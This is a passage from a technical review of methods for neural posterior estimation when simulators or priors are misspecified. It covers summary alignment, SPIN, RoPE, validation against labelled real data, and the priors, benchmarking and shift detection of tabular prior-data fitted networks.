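Elsemüller and colleagues' experiment on blurred digits tested both versions and covered two kinds of contamination. The parameters were the 256 pixels of the original image, which a simulated camera blurred. The researchers trained the networks on 50,000 simulated pairs and used 1,000 altered images to adapt and test them. The table gives the normalized root-mean-square error in the recovered image, averaged over three training runs. The second row shows results for a network trained on simulations with artificial noise added.

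| Method | Different digit collection (wrong prior) | Stronger blur | 10% of pixels set to black or white | Two rows set to black |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Added noise | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| MMD, λ = 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| MMD, λ = 1 | 0.393 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

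With a suitable λ, alignment reduced the error in all three cases where the camera differed from the simulator, but increased it when the digits differed. Training with artificial noise worked best when the real fault resembled that noise. Elsemüller and colleagues draw the same overall conclusion in the published version of the study, which also covers practical applications.

In the last row, alignment went too far. The distance between real and simulated summaries fell to zero because the summaries had lost all useful information. An analyst could notice this from the error on simulated images, which was also about 0.32. The harm from a wrong prior is harder to notice. With the wrong prior, the MMD network with λ = 0.01 had a smaller error than the unadapted network on held-out simulated images (0.064 against 0.076) but a larger error on the real images.

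Another failure of this kind occurred in a simpler benchmark, where the parameters were the two means of a Gaussian. When the real noise was larger than assumed, the adversarial version failed to align the summaries and gave poor posteriors, although it did as well as the other methods on simulated data. When some observations were contaminated, both alignment methods came closer to the true parameters than the exact posterior did, so anyone comparing them with a reference sampler would have mistaken this improvement for an error.

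### Choosing a method without true parameters

When an analyst has no labels, Elsemüller and colleagues recommend checking whether alignment has helped by comparing the adapted network with an unadapted one. The adapted network should make the real and simulated summaries more alike. It should also have a lower *posterior predictive distance*, the average distance between the real data and data simulated from the posterior.

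This works for most of the image results. When 10 percent of the pixels were black or white, adversarial alignment with λ = 0.1 reduced the predictive distance from 0.090 to 0.034 and also reduced the error. With the different digit collection, alignment made the summaries more alike but raised the predictive distance from 0.081 to 0.152, a correct sign that it had done harm.

The predictive distance does not always identify the best method. With stronger blur, the MMD version with λ = 0.01 had the lowest distance (0.012), but adversarial alignment with the same λ (0.015) recovered the images more accurately. The assumed camera blurs too little, so a slightly blurred inferred image can match the observation better than the true image. In the Gaussian benchmark, the predictive distance revealed the failures under a wrong prior but barely changed under wrong noise or contamination.

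### Preserving information during alignment

Matching the overall distributions of summaries does not ensure that each real data set keeps the information about its own parameter. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, try to prevent this loss with a method called SPIN. It trains two translation networks, G to make simulated data look real and F to make real data look simulated:

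1. Take a simulated data set x with a known parameter θ.
2. Translate it with G so that it resembles real data.
3. Translate the result back with F.
4. Penalize the translators if the posterior network no longer gives θ a high density.

The penalty is the average of −log q(θ | F(G(x))). Subtracting it from the entropy of the prior gives a lower bound on the *mutual information* between the parameter and the translated data, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. A small penalty therefore guarantees that the round trip has kept much of the information about the parameter. For a real data set, the analyst applies F and gives the result to the posterior network.

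Jang and colleagues compared SPIN with both alignment methods on four problems, using the true parameters only for scoring. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the posterior mean, averaged over five training runs.

| Problem | No adaptation | MMD | Adversarial | SPIN without the penalty | SPIN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Epidemic with delayed weekend reports | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
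| Pendulum with friction | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.572 | 0.344 | 0.287 |
| Wind tunnel | 7.77 | 4.11 | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.10 |
| Light tunnel | 66.2 | 57.5 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 35.3 |

SPIN was clearly more accurate on the pendulum task and on the light tunnel task, which was to infer the settings of a real optical device. It made no difference on the epidemic task, where the simulator was only slightly wrong. In the wind tunnel, its point estimates were no better than those of MMD alignment, but the average log density at the true hatch position rose from −26.3 to −10.0. The posteriors were still badly calibrated. Averaged over all credibility levels, coverage differed from the nominal level by 28 percentage points, compared with 42 without adaptation.

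All four problems involve a faulty simulator, and none was designed to test a wrong prior. The justification for the method assumes that translated simulations and their parameters have the same joint distribution as real data and their parameters, but nobody can check this without real labels. The penalty applies only to simulated data sets that are translated and then translated back.

The Gaussian example shows how this assumption can fail. If the real sample means center on 3, G can add 3 to every reading and F can subtract it. Both translations then match the distributions perfectly, and applying one after the other recovers the original reading. The resulting posteriors are correct if an instrument has added 3 to every reading, but every posterior is wrong by about 3 if the real parameters follow N(3, 1). A posterior predictive check cannot distinguish the two cases, because the simulated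 sample means are about 3 lower than the real ones in both.

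## Validation against labelled real data

A single labelled case would usually show whether an instrument has added 3 to every reading or the real parameters follow N(3, 1). If the sample mean is 3.2 and an independent measurement puts the true parameter at 0.2, the instrument has added 3. If the independent measurement is also 3.2, the prior is wrong.

A labelled case is a real data set whose true parameter is known from another source, as the experimenters knew the position of the hatch in the wind tunnel. An analyst can use a set of such cases to compute the loss and the coverage on real data.

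### Counting covered intervals

Suppose a scientist has 50 labeled data sets from the Gaussian example with a real noise standard deviation of 3, and checks whether each of the network's 95 percent intervals contains the true parameter. If the assumed process were right, about 47 or 48 intervals would contain it, and the chance of 44 or fewer doing so would be about 4 percent. But the network's coverage on these data is 49 percent, so only about 24 intervals contain the true parameter, about 15 standard deviations below the number expected under the assumed process.

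Even ten labelled cases would usually be enough to reveal the fault. Three or more misses among them would occur about 1 percent of the time if the intervals had the right coverage, and about 95 percent of the time here. The fault also shows in the loss, which would average about 3.07 nats over the 50 cases, give or take 0.9, compared with −0.889 on simulated data.

Labels also reveal faults that leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged. If the instrument reverses the sign of every reading, only about 4 of the 50 intervals contain the true parameter. Labels can also show that a mismatch is harmless. If the real parameters follow N(1, 1) instead of N(0, 1), a test on the inputs may detect the change, but about 47 or 48 of the 50 intervals still contain the true parameter.

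A small labeled set is much less useful for detecting small faults. If a network's posterior standard deviation is 17 percent too small, its 95 percent intervals contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. A test that flags the network when 44 or fewer of 50 intervals contain the true value would detect this fault only 38 percent of the time. A similar test with 200 cases would detect it about 85 percent of the time. If 48 of 50 intervals contain the true value, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the coverage runs from 86 to 99.5 percent, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider one.

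Validation results on labelled data hold only for cases from the same source as the labelled ones. If the instrument's noise increases next year, results from this year's labels will not reflect the change. The labelled cases may also be unusual, like the quasars that astronomers choose for detailed observation.

A small labelled sample can also miss rare cases. If a fault affects 1 percent of data sets, there is a 61 percent chance that a sample of 50 contains none of them. If a particular kind of failure never occurs in 50 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

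No one can collect labels for some parameters, such as the drift in a model of decision-making or the masses of merging black holes. AppliedAI's review lists cosmology and neuroscience as fields where labeled data may not exist.

### Using labels to correct the posterior

Labels can also help repair the network's output. In the Gaussian example, the errors are typically about three times the posterior standard deviation. The scientist could estimate that ratio to within about 10 percent from the 50 cases and widen the intervals to match. Most faults need a more complicated correction.

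Wehenkel and colleagues developed a method for parameters that are expensive to measure but not impossible, such as properties of a patient's heart and arteries that doctors would like to infer from noninvasive signals. They call it *robust posterior estimation* (RoPE), and it uses a small set of labeled real cases, the *calibration set*:

1. Train a summary network h and a posterior network q on simulated pairs, as in ordinary neural posterior estimation.
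2. For each labeled real case, run the simulator several times at the true parameter and average the summaries that h gives.
3. Make a copy of h, called g, and adjust it until its summary of each labeled real data set is close to that average.
4. Take a batch of unlabeled real data sets and a large batch of new simulations. Match them by optimal transport, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between the real summary from g and the simulated summary from h.
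5. For each real data set, average the posteriors of the simulations matched to it, using the strength of each match as its weight.

The result for real data set i is

posterior for xᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ q(θ | x̃ⱼ)

where x̃ⱼ is the j-th simulation and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. The method assumes that the real data contain no information about the parameter beyond what the matching simulated data contain. It therefore cannot learn from a feature of the real data that depends on the parameter but is missing from the simulator.

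The setting γ controls how widely the transport step spreads each real data set's weight. The table shows its effect in the Gaussian example with a noise standard deviation of 3. The calculation assumes large batches and ample labels, and uses the sample mean as the summary.

| γ | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Close to 0 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 95% |
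| 0.5 | 0.49 | More than 99% |
| Very large | 1.00 | 95% |

When γ is close to 0, the method matches each real data set almost entirely to a single simulation and returns that simulation's overconfident posterior. When γ is very large, it weights every simulation equally and returns the prior. A value of 0.15 gives the correct posterior width here. Wehenkel and colleagues recommend a value between 0.1 and 1, tuned on held-out labeled cases, or 0.5 if none can be held out.

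The evaluation covered six problems, with 2,000 labelled cases for each. Four used synthetic data in place of real measurements: tumour cells, an epidemic, a pendulum with friction, and blood-pressure waves from arteries whose lengths vary although the simulator holds them fixed. The other two used measurements from the wind tunnel and the light tunnel. With γ fixed at 0.5, RoPE was the only method whose posteriors were consistently well calibrated, or slightly too wide, and still much more informative than the prior. This held even with the smallest calibration sets.

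With larger calibration sets, networks trained directly on the labeled cases matched or outperformed RoPE on most problems, though they tended to be overconfident. RoPE remained the best method on the light tunnel problem even with more than 1,000 labels. Ordinary neural posterior estimation did best on the epidemic problem because the simulator was only slightly wrong.

Wehenkel and colleagues also tested the method's two main parts separately. Adjusting the summary network without optimal transport gave poor results on every problem except the epidemic. Optimal transport without the adjustment did about as well as the full method on the tumor, blood-pressure and wind-tunnel problems, but clearly worse on the pendulum and the light tunnel. So in half of the problems, using labels for training did little to improve the posteriors, but labels were still essential for discovering this. Wehenkel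 and colleagues advise trying transport alone on labeled test cases before using any labels for training.

### The pull toward the prior

In the standard version of RoPE, every simulation must receive the same total weight. As the number of simulations grows, the average of the posteriors over the whole batch therefore approaches the prior. Exact posteriors also average to the prior when the prior is right. The proof for RoPE covers only the average, although AppliedAI's review describes each posterior as approaching the prior.

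This constraint can do harm when the prior is wrong. If the real parameters follow N(2, 1) instead of N(0, 1), matching with a small γ pairs a real sample mean of 2 with a simulated one near 0, so the posteriors are about 2 too low. A looser version of the method, which can leave some simulations unused, did better than the standard version when Wehenkel and colleagues gave the pendulum and light-tunnel simulators the wrong prior. They recommend a mild form of this looser version as a default.

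They also expect the posterior to return to the prior when no simulation matches a real data set well, but the squared distance does not guarantee this. A real summary far above all the simulated ones is still closest to the highest of them, so the method may return a narrow posterior at the edge of the simulated range.

RoPE's calibration set should come from the same distribution as the unlabeled cases, and Senouf and colleagues point out that the method needs a whole batch of those cases at inference time. *MA-SBI* (2026) reports that with only three test observations on a standard benchmark, a classifier distinguished RoPE's posterior draws from reference draws with an accuracy of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. RoPE also needs more data when there are more parameters, both to adjust the summary network and to find meaningful matches.

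Ruhlmann and colleagues use the calibration set differently. They train a posterior network on simulations, then use the labeled cases to train a second model that transforms the network's output. In their experiments, RoPE's posteriors were often too flat, and the new method did substantially better in both tunnels when there were few labels. All the methods they compared improved with more labels.

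### Networks trained on synthetic tables

Labels are much easier to obtain when the target is a column in a table. An analyst can hide some of the known entries, predict them, and compare the predictions with the true values. Analysts can use this method to test *prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), which learn from many synthetic tables to predict missing labels in a new one. TabPFN, which did well on the quasars, and TabICL, a similar network, are both PFNs.

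A report on one recent group of such networks, Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), describes the usual training procedure:

1. Draw a mechanism φ from a prior p(φ). This is usually a *structural causal model*, a random diagram of variables in which each variable is a noisy function of those that point to it.
2. Generate a table from φ, with some variables as feature columns and one as the target.
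3. Split the rows into context rows D, whose labels the network sees, and query rows, whose labels it must predict.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the query rows, and repeat with a new table.

For a query row with features x* and label y*, the expected loss is

L(q) = E[ −log q(y* | x*, D) ], where φ is a draw from p(φ) and the rows are draws from φ

This loss has the same form as the one in neural posterior estimation, with the hidden label in place of the parameter. It is minimized by the *posterior predictive distribution*, which averages the predictions of all the mechanisms in the prior, weighting each by how well it explains the table. When a user supplies a real table, its labeled rows serve as the context.

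A held-out loss on synthetic tables therefore has the same limitation as a validation loss on simulated measurements. Neuralk-AI states that a PFN works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior. *What You Pretrain On Matters* argues that standard priors leave out features of real tables such as hidden common causes, values missing for a reason, and differences between context rows and query rows.

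Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that more context rows do not always make up for a wrong prior. Suppose the prior contains two kinds of table. In the first, the feature follows N(0, 1) and 90 percent of labels are 1. In the second, the feature follows N(3, 1) and 10 percent of labels are 1. In the real table, the feature follows N(3, 1) and 90 percent of labels are 1.

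Neither kind of table fits the data. On average, each row's feature favors the second kind by 4.5 nats, while its label favors the first by only about 1.8. The exact posterior therefore concentrates on the second kind and gives label 1 a probability of 10 percent, when the true figure is 90 percent. Adding rows only concentrates it further. A prior that drew the features and the labeling rule independently would include the right combination, but Kobialka and colleagues show that the priors of current PFNs generally do not draw them independently.

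### Tests on real tables

Despite these problems, PFNs do very well on real data. TabArena, a public benchmark, scores models on the hidden labels of 51 real data sets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. According to Neuralk-AI, models of this type lead the benchmark, ahead of carefully tuned decision-tree methods. On November 16, 2026, Neuralk-AI's Seldon model, trained only on synthetic tables, ranked fourth of 109 entries. These results on real labels are good evidence that synthetic training transfers to many real tables.

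The evidence is sound only if the network was not trained on the test tables. Some developers add real tables to the training data, and these can overlap with the benchmarks. *FTFM* (2026) removed 15 of the 123 tables in its collection because they also appeared in TabArena or a related benchmark, BeyondArena.

A high rank on TabArena also does not certify a model for a particular table. But a user with labels can hide some of them and measure the model's error on those rows, which takes little computation because the network needs no retraining. If the user will apply the model to new patients or later months, the rows with hidden labels should also come from new patients or later months.

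PFNs can also be used within simulation-based inference, which then involves two assumed processes, the PFN's prior and the simulator. In *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) arranged simulated data and parameters as a table and used TabPFN to compute summaries. The summaries kept much of the information about each parameter but often less about how the parameters vary together. Pickens and colleagues note that the result depends on how well TabPFN's prior matches the simulator. With real measurements, it would also depend on how well the simulator matches reality.

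### How closely a network matches its own prior

A PFN may make errors because its prior is wrong or because it approximates the prior's exact predictions poorly. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate the two. They compare a network's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true mechanism behind each real table:

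excess loss = misfit + λ (approximation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support

Here λ is the share of real cases that the prior could produce, and the terms are as follows:

- *Misfit* is the distance from the real mechanisms to the closest ones in the prior.
- *Approximation* is the network's average distance from the exact predictions of its prior, measured on synthetic tables.
- *Context* is the loss that even exact predictions incur, because a limited number of rows leaves the mechanism uncertain.
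- *Transport* corrects for how often the network meets tables on which it does well or badly.
- *Off-support* is the network's loss, relative to the closest mechanism in the prior, in cases that the prior cannot produce.

Training directly targets only the approximation term. The misfit, transport and off-support terms depend on the real tables, and Hülskamp and colleagues describe measuring those three terms as an open problem.

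Nobody can compute exact predictions for the priors of current PFNs, so they could measure the approximation term only with a simplified prior. They kept TabICL's generator of realistic features but produced the labels with a small random neural network, for which they could run MCMC. They then trained versions of TabICL on this prior and on a simpler one with Gaussian features, and compared them with pools of 24 MCMC chains on tables with up to 4,096 context rows.

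On average, the networks' predictions were very close to those from MCMC, but the errors were concentrated in a few inputs. With 1,024 or more context rows, the worst 10 percent of inputs, which lay near the boundary between the classes, accounted for over 80 percent of the total divergence. The network was well calibrated overall, so a calibration test would not have revealed these errors.

Hülskamp and colleagues also tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs by multiplying Gaussian features by 1.5, 2 or 3. The labeling rule stayed the same, so this was a pure covariate shift and the exact predictions were still the right target. With 64 or more context rows, the gap between the network and MCMC grew as the features moved further from the training range.

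Training on more than about 10,000 synthetic tables only slightly reduced the differences between small, independently trained TabICL networks. The share of TabArena predictions on which they disagreed fell from 9.1 to 7.6 percent. An ensemble of eight full-size networks did better than its average member on all 51 TabArena data sets. As with other ensembles, disagreement does not reveal errors that all the networks share.

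### Detecting harmful shift

Most PFN priors draw the context rows and the query rows from the same mechanism, so a network can fail without warning if the query rows come from a different population. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a test for this, called CALD. It uses a labeled *anchor set* from the original population and an unlabeled batch of new rows:

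1. Record the network's predictions for the new rows.
2. Briefly retrain its final layers to predict the anchor labels correctly and, at the same time, to contradict its own predictions for the new rows.
3. Record the loss on the anchor set.
4. Repeat the procedure with many batches from the original population, and raise an alarm if the new batch gives a lower anchor loss than 95 percent of them.

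If the new rows resemble the anchor set, the two goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are very different from the anchor set, the network can make contradictory predictions on them without doing worse on the anchors.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 data sets, with TabPFN and TabICL as the networks. They counted a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. The table shows eight of the results.

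| Data set | Drop in accuracy (points) | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covertype | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | 4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Folktables | 3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Diabetes Readmission | −2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Adult Income | −9.4 | 0% | 0% |

With TabICL, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99 percent of the time, but it also nearly always raised a false alarm for Diabetes Readmission, where accuracy had improved. It still balanced detection and false alarms better than any of the 15 other methods compared, most of which either missed more harmful shifts or raised alarms at almost any change.

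These results are somewhat favorable to CALD, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each data set using examples of the shift it had to detect. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average. With a fixed rate and 50 reference batches, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 7 percent.

CALD needs labels only from the original population, so it has the same limits as other tests on unlabeled inputs. Nguyen and colleagues exclude pure prior shift and concept shift, such as the factory's swapped tags, from its scope.

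### Distances between synthetic and real tables

One could try to judge a prior by how closely its tables resemble real ones, which requires neither training a network nor collecting labels. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried this with the priors of four PFNs in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*. They described each table by 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells and the balance between classes, and drew 1,024 synthetic tables from each prior. They counted a real data set as covered if it was closer to some synthetic table than that table's fifth-nearest synthetic neighbor is.

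The best prior, TabICLv2's, covered 57.9 percent of TabArena's classification data sets. TabSwift's prior, which Zhao and colleagues had to reconstruct from its published description, covered none. Models whose priors were closer to the real data generally performed better, but this was largely because TabICLv2 ranked first on both measures. The association mostly disappeared once they removed each model's average closeness. The models also differed in design and training, so the comparison cannot show that a closer prior caused better performance.

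In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) removed those differences by training the same small network separately on 250,000 tables from each of 11 priors. They scored the trained networks on 16 TabArena data sets by ROC AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best synthetic priors averaged about 0.866. Two priors built from real tables did worse, with 0.844 when the target was a randomly chosen column and 0.781 when it was always the original target column.

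The likely reason is that a limited collection of real tables has too little variety, especially when the target is always the same. One synthetic prior, which labels rows with a nearest-neighbor rule, was among the least similar to the real tables but still scored 0.846. Resemblance to real data, as measured by these statistics, was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

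Hülskamp and colleagues say such attempts have had limited success. They cite both studies and *Mind the Gap?* (Davies, de Menezes e Silva Filho and Ajmeri, 2026), which compares synthetic tables with curated collections and with tables gathered from the web.

Distances can be more informative when both sets of data are real. *TabMF* (2026) used a network to represent each data set as a point and measured the distance between the original and shifted versions of nine real prediction tasks. The ranking of the tasks by distance had a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking by loss of accuracy. But the accuracy figures came from real labels, and nine tasks are too few to show that the relationship would hold for a new one.
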